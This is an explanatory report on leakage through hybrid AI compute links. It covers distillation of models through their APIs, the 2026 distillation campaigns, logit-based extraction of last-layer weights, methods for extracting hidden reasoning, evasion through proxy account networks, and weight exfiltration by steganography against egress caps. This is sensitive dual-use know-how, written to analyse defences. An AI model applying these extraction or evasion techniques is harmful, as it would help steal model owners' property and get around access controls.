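# Data leakage through APIs that link foreign and domestic compute

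## What links foreign and domestic compute, and what crosses the link

A hybrid link is the set of interfaces through which computers in one country and computers in another work as a single system. Such links have become common in artificial intelligence for commercial reasons. A few companies train the strongest models, their customers are all over the world, and the models run wherever chips and electricity are available. An American model may run in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and a British government chatbot may fetch its answers from Ireland. In each case, one organisation's secrets pass through machines that another organisation owns or runs. These secrets include the model itself, its training data, and what users type into it.

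### How a model produces an answer

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have suitable chips and the code that combines the weights in the right order. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte (TB), which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

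Inference is running a trained model on an input. Software first splits the text into tokens, pieces of about four characters each in English, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, multiplying them by weights in each layer to produce intermediate results called activations. After the last layer, the model outputs raw scores, called logits, for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

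The user normally sees only the chosen tokens, which are a tiny part of what the machine computed. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and stores each score in two bytes, the logits behind one token take up 200,000 bytes, while the token itself takes up about four bytes as text. At 10,000 two-byte activations per token, a prompt of 2,000 tokens produces about 40 megabytes of activations at each layer. The application programming interface (API), which defines the requests one system may send another and the responses it gets back, determines whether any logits or activations leave the machine. An API can return text alone, or text with some of the scores.

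Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a machine normally has to decrypt the data to compute on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that inference requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights. In June 2025 they judged methods for computing on encrypted data too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Most of the problems with hybrid links arise because some machine must hold the model and the user's question in readable form, and someone has physical access to that machine.

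### Four arrangements

**A foreign model in a partner's data centre.** Stargate UAE is a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the announcement on the Emirati president's website, the local company G42 builds it and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The cluster has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt inside a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will serve large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The UAE has promised controls against diversion of the technology.

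Chavez (2025), in the Georgetown University policy study *U.S. AI Statecraft*, expects American firms to operate the AI systems while the UAE keeps physical control of the site through G42. G42 probably owns the chips too, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of large data centres. The UAE's national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls G42, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times (2026).

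The cluster was not yet in service when Epoch AI updated its entry on 18 November 2026. The entry put the computing power in use at zero, but that figure is uncertain because the newest satellite image was a year old. In December G42's data-centre subsidiary Khazna announced it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

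A domestic service can call a foreign model's API, as GOV.UK Chat does to answer questions about British government services. In a trial that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology documented in October 2025, up to 2,000 people could use it for four weeks. A user's question goes first to the government's own software, which rejects it if it contains anything that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. Otherwise, the software stores the question and sends it, with extracts from government web pages, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on Amazon's Bedrock service in Ireland. The answer comes back, and another model checks it before it reaches the user. The government keeps both question and answer for 12 months. The version described in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) still runs on Bedrock and Claude.

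According to the Government Digital Service (GDS) privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, Anthropic built the model but receives none of the questions. The notice describes the data as sitting on systems "only controlled by GDS and run for us by AWS", Amazon's cloud. That description is generous, because a cloud account gives the government control over settings and permissions, but the machines still belong to Amazon.

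**One workload split across two sites.** Microsoft promises European customers that it will process their data inside its EU Data Boundary. But when its Copilot assistant uses an Anthropic model in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, the model runs outside the boundary while the document and the Office software remain inside, according to Microsoft's documentation for administrators. Customers may not notice that their data is being processed outside the boundary. According to Microsoft's general guidance, Anthropic models are off by default for customers in the EU Data Boundary and the UK, but a separate setting for the Office programs is on by default for organisations there that joined after 25 March 2026.

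With Copilot, whole passages of text cross the link. Engineers can make a finer split by dividing the model itself and running the first layers at one site and the rest at another. In this technique, called split inference, activations cross the link and the original text stays at the first site.

**Foreign software run by a local operator.** HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans data centres full of NVIDIA chips running NVIDIA's software, beginning with 18,000 chips. Chavez expects HUMAIN to own and operate the entire computing stack there. (In a separate Saudi project, Amazon will operate its own servers and services.) HUMAIN is a looser fit than the other cases because NVIDIA supplies the chips and their software but does not run a cloud for it. In such a set-up, no foreign engineer needs to be on site, and software updates, fault reports and requests for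 help make up most of what still crosses the border.

### Who distrusts whom

Three roles recur in these arrangements. The model owner holds the rights to a model and wants to keep its weights secret. The data owner is the person or organisation whose prompts, files or records the model processes. The hosting partner owns or runs the machines on the other side of the link. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a design for isolating programs on shared machines, treats all three as mutually distrustful.

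The model owner worries that the hosting partner will copy the weights off the machines, and that customers will learn enough from the model's answers to build an imitation. The data owner worries that the partner will read patient files in memory, or that the model owner will keep them in a log. The hosting partner has few secrets of its own, but it runs other people's code, which may attack its machines or its other customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list a requirement for the host, which is to serve the model while assuring the other parties that it cannot reach their weights and data.

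One firm may hold two roles. A developer that serves its model from its own data centre is both model owner and hosting partner, so its weights are not exposed to a separate host, but the data owner faces a single company that sees everything. HUMAIN would be in this position if it trained Saudi models on its own machines. Several firms can also share one role. In Abu Dhabi, G42 has the building and probably the chips, while OpenAI and Oracle run what is on them. The roles are almost fully separate in GOV.UK Chat, where Anthropic owns the model, Amazon runs the machines, and the questions belong to the government and its users.

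### The work, the administration and the logs

The data plane is the set of interfaces that carry prompts, answers, files and, in split inference, activations. People who ask whether "the data stays in the country" usually mean this traffic.

The control plane handles administration, including identities, keys, configuration, updates and support access. It carries far less traffic than the data plane but may matter more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an operator with no right to log in to a server can often still use the control plane to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security policy. Duplicating the server also copies the data on it.

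Telemetry is the stream of logs, metrics and crash reports that a system sends to whoever maintains it. It tends to flow in the opposite direction from the secrets people are watching, and engineers set it up to find bugs and seldom think of it as an export of data. GOV.UK Chat sends usage data to two Google services for analysis, so Google handles information about users' questions even though it has no part in answering them. The Government Digital Service discloses this, but many operators are less open about their own telemetry.

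### A developer, a partner and a hospital

In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A owns a model with 1 TB of weights and serves it from a partner's site in country B to a hospital, also in B. The developer is the model owner, the hospital is the data owner, and the partner is the host. The table lists what moves between them, including some optional flows, and who could read each flow if it were unprotected.

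| Flow | Direction | Channel | Who could read it unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, at installation and with each new version | A to B | Control plane | Partner |
| Serving software and its updates | A to B | Control plane | Partner |
| Keys, passwords and configuration | A to B | Control plane | Partner |
| Remote support sessions | Commands A to B, screens B to A | Control plane | Developer's engineers; partner |
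| Prompts and patient files | Hospital to partner's site, inside B | Data plane | Partner; developer, if its staff administer the servers |
| Answers | Partner's site to hospital, inside B | Data plane | Hospital; partner; developer, on the same condition |
| Logits, if the API returns them | Partner's site to hospital, inside B | Data plane | Hospital; partner |
| Overflow requests, when the site in B is full | B to A, answers back to B | Data plane | Developer; partner |
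| Activations, if some layers run in A | Both ways | Data plane | Developer; partner |
| Hospital records for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) | Hospital to partner's site, perhaps on to A | Data plane | Partner; developer, if the records go on to A |
| Logs, metrics and crash reports | B to A | Telemetry | Developer; partner |

The network companies that carry the traffic could also read it. Ordinary encryption in transit, which GOV.UK Chat uses, prevents this, but the protection ends at the machine that does the computing.

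The partner appears in every row, but a hospital might overlook the developer's entries. In the basic set-up, a contract could truthfully say that the patient files never leave B, even though pieces of them reach A in a crash report, on an engineer's screen, or in a request that B had no capacity to handle.

These flows can leak in different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. Some leakage happens even when the API works as designed and no one has broken in. The hospital pays for answers, each answer reveals a little about the model, and a customer who collects enough of them can use them to train another model. The API's designers can limit this by returning less information or returning it more slowly.

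Other leaks happen only when there is a fault, such as a bug that shows one patient's answer to another user, an error message that includes part of the system's memory, or a log store that an administrator has left open to the internet. Faults are unpredictable, but the people responsible can repair them once they know about them.

A partner's staff with access to the machines could copy the drive, take a snapshot of the server or read the memory while the model runs, even if the API is restrictive and has no bugs. They could also take data much faster than through the API. If the hospital sends 10,000 requests a day and each answer is 6 kilobytes, the answers total 60 megabytes a day and would take about 45 years to reach 1 TB. Someone with physical access to the server could copy that much in an afternoon. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this kind of leak by keeping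 data in hardware-protected areas that the machine's operator should be unable to read.

### Why the border matters

A domestic cloud company has much the same access to its machines as a foreign one, and security abroad is not necessarily worse. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a tour of a data centre that G42 and Microsoft use. Company representatives said its security matched normal American commercial practice, and the CSIS visitors found no evidence to the contrary. The report questions whether commercial-grade security will hold against state-backed thieves in either the UAE or the United States. It also says that hosting weights abroad raises the risk of theft, particularly where a site's security is poor.

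The biggest change is in which law applies. The partner answers to the courts and security agencies of B, which may order it to hand over what it holds and forbid it to tell the developer. Any hospital data that reaches A is likewise exposed to A's courts and security agencies. For personal data stored outside the UK, the Government Digital Service relies on standard contractual clauses or a UK transfer agreement. Such instruments bind the companies that sign them, but not a foreign government.

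The developer can revoke a password from A, but it cannot stop a technician with access to the hardware in B from pulling out a drive or attaching a probe to the memory. Even designs that assume a hostile cloud operator may not protect against physical attacks, which Ghosn and colleagues exclude from what their current system defends against. Hardware in B is also exposed to damage there. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Emirati planners now expect to spread most of the Stargate campus over several locations, which makes sense as protection against missiles but gives anyone trying to keep weights secret more buildings to guard and more links between them.

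Remedies are also weaker. A developer that suspects theft has to gather evidence on premises it does not control and then, unless the contract names another forum, sue in B, possibly against a company close to B's government. Even if it won damages, the copy would still exist. Microsoft seems to have anticipated this problem, since its 2024 agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE as of October 2025.

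## Copying a model from its answers

A customer can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. The method, called distillation, is to train one model on the outputs of another. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a problem when a company distils somebody else's model without permission.

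The hospital in country B could distill the model using the API it already pays for, and so could anyone who can get access by posing as a hospital.

### Training the student

The copier first chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an approximate version of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

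Next, the copier collects the answers and cleans them. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then saved the transcripts and converted them into training data. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean the reasoning it had captured and to score and filter training data.

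The last step is to train the student. At each position t in a collected answer, the student reads the context c, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, and assigns a probability q to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss from text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

Here yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote at position t. The loss is small if the student gave that token a high probability. If the API also returns the teacher's own probabilities p for the whole vocabulary, the student can learn from all of them at once:

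loss from probabilities = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log q(v | cₜ)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when q equals p everywhere.

Averaged over enough answers sampled from the teacher, the two losses come to the same thing, so text alone is sufficient if there is plenty of it. Full probabilities get there with far fewer queries. Suppose the teacher gives a rare diagnosis a 1% chance of being the next word. A copier who sees only text will meet that word about once in 100 samples, and needs roughly 10,000 samples to estimate its probability to within a tenth of its value. One response with full probabilities contains the number. (The copier can use it directly only if the student splits text into the same tokens as the teacher, and models from different developers often don't.)

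A student model learns more from a reasoning trace, the working that the original model writes before its final answer, than from the answer alone. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single token, which gives the student one position to learn from. A trace of 500 tokens gives it 500 and shows the intermediate steps that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. This explains why the copiers in the 2026 campaigns tried so hard to obtain Claude's reasoning.

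The teacher model can also be used to grade answers, as Anthropic reports DeepSeek did by having Claude score them against a rubric. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A grade is only a few bytes long, so the volume of text leaving an API can understate how much a copier is learning.

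### What logits reveal about the weights

Logits also carry information about the weights themselves. Just before it produces them, a model holds a list of d numbers called the hidden state, h, where d is the model's hidden width. It multiplies this list by the matrix of its last layer, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

The result z is the list of logits. The width is typically a few thousand and the vocabulary around 100,000, so a few thousand numbers determine all 100,000 logits.

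In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, every list of logits is a combination of the same two columns of W, so all the outputs lie on a plane in five-dimensional space. A customer who collects three of them will find that the third is a combination of the first two, and can conclude that the width is 2. The same holds for a real model, whose logit lists span at most d dimensions. The copier keeps sending prompts until new outputs stop adding dimensions, then counts the dimensions to find the width.

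Rounding errors make it hard to count the independent directions in the collected outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by measuring how far the outputs extend in each direction and looking for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The same calculation gives the copier the last layer's weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown d-by-d matrix G. The copier cannot determine G from logits alone, because W h equals (W G)(G⁻¹ h), so a model with both parts changed in this way would give identical outputs.

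No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logits, so they had to reconstruct them. They could do this because OpenAI's API at the time returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. In one version of the attack, the customer lowers a single token's logit by 1 and measures the change in the most likely token's probability. If the lowered token had a probability of 1%, the most likely token's probability rises by about 0.6% of its value. The customer can calculate the lowered token's original probability from the size of this rise, and repeating the process for each token gives the full list of probabilities.

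With OpenAI's permission, researchers extracted the full last layers of two small models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the data.

The last layer is a small part of a large model, so the finding was alarming mainly because it was the first of its kind. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, so its last layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath.

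OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of each output token and no longer let customers bias the logits.

Even where an API still gives out more than that, removing the ambiguity in G is impractical for large models. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and anyone who knows the ellipsoid's exact shape can narrow G down to a rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated that finding this shape for a model as wide as Llama 3 70B would require about 33.6 million outputs,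 which would have cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid would then take thousands of years on their 64 processors.

Ellis and colleagues tested methods that the newer APIs still allow. They fed models strings of emoji, Braille and other unlikely text, which leave a model very unsure what comes next, and repeated each prompt up to a million times. Eventually the same tokens appeared under thousands of different prompts, which filled in a smaller table of log-probabilities that the team could use to estimate the model's width. They estimated the number of layers from response times, since the time a model takes to read a very long prompt grows roughly with layers × width × length².

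Across 32 open models, the attack's estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models above 3 billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even when it was given the correct width. The attack typically used 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, and a busy commercial service would probably give noisier timings.

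*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that a table of a modern model's logits, with many openings of a text as rows and many continuations as columns, has few independent dimensions. The paper builds on a proof that a model with this property is essentially equivalent to a much simpler network, in which each new token updates a small hidden state by a linear rule. This property is a reason to keep logits private, although nobody has used it to copy a commercial model.

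Logits stored in a hosting partner's logs may also reveal patients' questions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that a full set of next-token probabilities encodes the model's final hidden state, up to a linear transformation. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct prompts from such probabilities.

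A customer who uses a current API as intended cannot extract the model's weights. Copying the model's behaviour is much easier, and several companies appear to have done it on a very large scale.

### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

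Other American companies reported similar activity that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. That is a small fraction of the number Anthropic reported.

In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September the total for Alibaba had grown to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. At the 6 kilobytes per answer assumed earlier for the hospital, 151 million answers come to about 0.9 terabytes. That is nearly the size of the hypothetical developer's weights,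 and although the answers are not the weights themselves, they provide a lot of material to learn from.

The September report named six other Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu and 400,000 to Xiaomi. Some of this traffic began as questions from the developers' own customers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' exchanges.

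Dividing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by the 3,500 accounts mentioned in the same report would overstate the average per account, because the 3,500 figure covers only the busiest day, when Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests. The report also mentions a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but this was only the first of two main pools, and the report doesn't give the size of the second. The table uses only pairs of figures that appear to cover the same traffic.

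| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
| Zhipu's reasoning extraction, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |
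| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day relay of customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |

The February average hides large differences, since Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account. The Zhipu row assumes the two figures cover the same ten days, which the report implies but doesn't state outright.

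Alibaba's totals are also hard to reconcile. If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day compared with 640,000 before. Either the campaign more than tripled in intensity after Anthropic exposed it, or Anthropic later recognised traffic that it had missed. The second explanation seems at least as likely to me, and it would mean that early counts of this kind tend to be too low.

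All of these figures come from Anthropic, which favours export controls against China and competes with the companies it accuses. It attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Still, three American developers separately reported the same behaviour, and the September report describes the methods in detail. I trust the claim that large-scale distillation happened more than the exact counts.

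The American government endorsed the accusation in September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

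At least one claim in the advisory cannot be right as written. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error casts doubt on the rest of the list.

### Spreading the traffic

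Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Copiers get around this by buying access from proxy services known as transfer stations. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with another.

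The same model is often sold in several places. A copier can send some requests to the developer's own API, some to a cloud platform that hosts the model, and some to an aggregator, a company that offers many developers' models through one interface. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, aggregators automatically obscure information about the user, and copiers have software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Copiers also spread their requests over several developers' models to get the best features of each.

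When a copier splits its requests among the developer, a cloud platform and an aggregator, each company sees only part of the traffic. The developer sees its own accounts, the cloud platform sees the accounts on its machines, and the aggregator may appear to both as a single large customer. A copier who makes 3 million requests a day could look like a few thousand ordinary users at one company and a growing software business at another.

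A hybrid link can make copying harder to detect, because the model owner may have deliberately given up its view of the traffic. With GOV.UK Chat, for example, Anthropic never sees the questions, so any check for distillation has to run on Amazon's or the government's side of the link. If the hosting partner has little interest in protecting another company's model, or has close ties to a rival developer, the model owner may learn of the copying only when a suspiciously similar model comes out.

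The partner may not need fraudulent accounts. Resellers already save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI developers, and a partner that handles unencrypted answers could do the same. The customers would write the prompts and pay for every query, and the model owner would see nothing unusual in its traffic.

### What the defences cost

Withholding logits is a cheap and effective defense against recovery of the last layer, but it does little against ordinary distillation, which works with text. Honest customers lose a useful way to see how sure a model is of each word. Those who used logit bias to keep answers within a fixed format, or to imitate fine-tuning, have to find another method. Carlini and colleagues suggested less restrictive options, such as letting customers forbid certain tokens but not adjust biases, or refusing requests that combine bias with log-probabilities,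 which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the logits also works, but makes them less useful to everyone.

Hiding a model's reasoning withholds more of what a copier wants. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the original later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and used them in new sessions to get Claude to output the full reasoning. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation.

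Under these measures, a hospital's doctors cannot inspect the full reasoning behind a model's recommendation, and its programmers may be unable to correct an earlier message without starting again. A summary of the reasoning may not be enough for medical or legal work, where someone has to justify the answer.

The figures in the table make rate limits look much weaker. The hypothetical hospital sends 10,000 requests a day, probably from one account, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 each on the campaign's busiest day and Moonshot's relay averaged six per account. A limit low enough to stop Moonshot would also cut off an office worker partway through a normal day. Limits do make copiers pay for more accounts, but transfer stations supply them in bulk.

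Identity checks make each of those accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require verification when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks don't prevent someone from using a key stolen from a company that passed honestly, or a legitimate customer from selling its transcripts. Customers have to submit documents and wait, and some have good reasons not to want a foreign AI company to hold a copy of their passport.

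Classifiers, programs that look for patterns across requests and accounts, seem to be the most useful defence so far. They can detect repeated prompts, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. Anthropic caught MiniMax during its campaign, but has not published how often its classifiers wrongly flag honest accounts. If the error rate were one honest account in a thousand, a service with 10 million accounts would flag 10,000 honest customers, nearly three times as many accounts as Alibaba used on its busiest day. A legitimate company that tests its product by sending thousands of similar prompts would be particularly likely to be flagged.

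Classifiers also need traffic to examine. Keeping prompts longer helps the provider connect accounts that look innocent individually, but it also leaves more data that could leak. A hospital that negotiated a promise of no retention would have to allow some retention or accept that the model owner will trust it less.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. I think this is the worst of the options for a service that handles anything important. A hospital mistaken for a copier could complain if it were blocked, but it would have no way of knowing that its answers were slightly worse. Copiers may well notice, since according to the advisory they run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A provider could limit the harm by altering only the style or the detail of the reasoning and never the facts,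 but this would also hinder copiers less.

Companies can reduce the fragmentation by sharing information. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one company's discovery of a proxy network can expose several campaigns elsewhere. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and the White House has offered to pass on what it knows, according to Security Management. However, a shared list of addresses and payment details can lead several providers to flag the same honest customer, which makes the mistake harder to correct. In a hybrid link, sharing may also mean sending customer metadata from B to A, the kind of transfer the hospital was trying to avoid.

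Each measure makes copying slower and more expensive, but a determined company with enough money can get past all of them. A model owner has to restrict who can use its best model if it needs to be sure nobody distils it. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

### How much the students owe their teachers

China's foreign ministry rejected the US advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Chinese embassy had already dismissed similar White House claims as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. The accused companies have been less vocal. Reuters' account of the September disclosure, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, includes no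 response from Alibaba or the other accused companies.

People who accept that the campaigns happened disagree about how much they matter. The American agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

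If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would total 150 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that developers use to train a large model from scratch. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens. Volume alone is a poor guide to what a company could gain, though, because developers teach skills such as reasoning and tool use late in training, with much smaller and better-chosen sets of examples. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores.

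The agencies' claim about the "core" goes well beyond the evidence they present. A developer training on another model's answers needs a capable model of its own to start from, and building one takes chips, data and engineers. Anthropic says that distillation at this scale requires access to advanced chips. Still, Alibaba would be unlikely to send as many as 3 million requests a day through fraudulent accounts if the answers did little for its models.

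To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the harvested answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do this properly, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

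## Weights leaving through a server the partner controls

Someone who controls the server that runs a model can try to take the model itself, rather than the imitation a customer gets by distilling it. In the example of the developer and the hospital, the developer's 1 TB of weights are stored on machines at the partner's site in country B. A dishonest engineer, an outside intruder, or the partner's own management acting on its government's orders could take control of one of those machines.

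The weights then have to leave the site. An inference server always has one open route out, because it must send answers to customers, and a person who controls the server can hide other data in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Filters for long strings of digits or improbable wording catch clumsy attempts, but Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues expect a capable attacker to evade them (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). The model owner can do better by limiting how much data leaves each day and checking that the model would really have given those answers.

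### Capping the traffic

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a protected site each day. It works because model weights are much larger than the text a model produces. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable governments, recommends building the limit into hardware so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software undetected. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic already limits egress.

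The time an attacker needs is:

days to copy = (S / c) / (E × q)

Here S is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the attacker first compresses them, E is the daily egress, and q is the share of that egress the attacker can use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) uses an equivalent formula that calculates the traffic from the number of accounts the attacker controls.

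Take a 1 TB model on a site that sends out 1 TB a day. If the attacker could use all the traffic, q would be 1 and the copy would take one day. At q = 0.005 the attacker can use only 5 gigabytes (GB) a day, and the copy takes 200 days. Compression shortens both times in proportion:

| Compression factor c | Days at q = 1 | Days at q = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 50 |
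| 10 | 0.1 | 20 |

Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than companies do in normal use, so a model owner shouldn't base its plans on the top row.

If an attacker used all the traffic to send out weights, customers would get no real answers and would soon complain. But a cap on traffic has to leave room for busy periods, so an attacker could use the spare capacity at quiet times. To prevent this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request.

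Slowing a theft helps only if defenders are trying to detect it. If they have a 1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time and a 20-day theft succeeds about 82% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a chance of only 0.1% a day, and at that rate even the 200-day theft succeeds about 82% of the time.

The cap protects best at a small site with a single purpose. If the developer set the cap at twice the hospital's 60 megabytes (MB) a day, copying out 1 TB of weights would take about 23 years, or a little over two years with tenfold compression. A site that serves a whole country has to send out far more data, so the cap protects it much less.

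Images and speech also raise the cap. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who gets ten pages of text a day receives 30 kilobytes, while one who also gets a picture and half an hour of speech receives about 30 megabytes. A developer can avoid most of this increase by letting only text leave the machines that hold the weights and generating the speech elsewhere.

A cap is harder to reconcile with split inference. If the hospital's 10,000 daily requests had 2,000 tokens each and the partner's site sent their activations to A, the site would send out about 400 GB a day. At that rate, 1 TB could leave in two and a half days, although with split inference the site would hold only some of the model's layers. Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap assumes a model much larger than the outputs that must leave, and that a site where this isn't true needs other controls. They wrote the standard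 for research networks with no outside connections, which differ greatly from a busy hybrid link.

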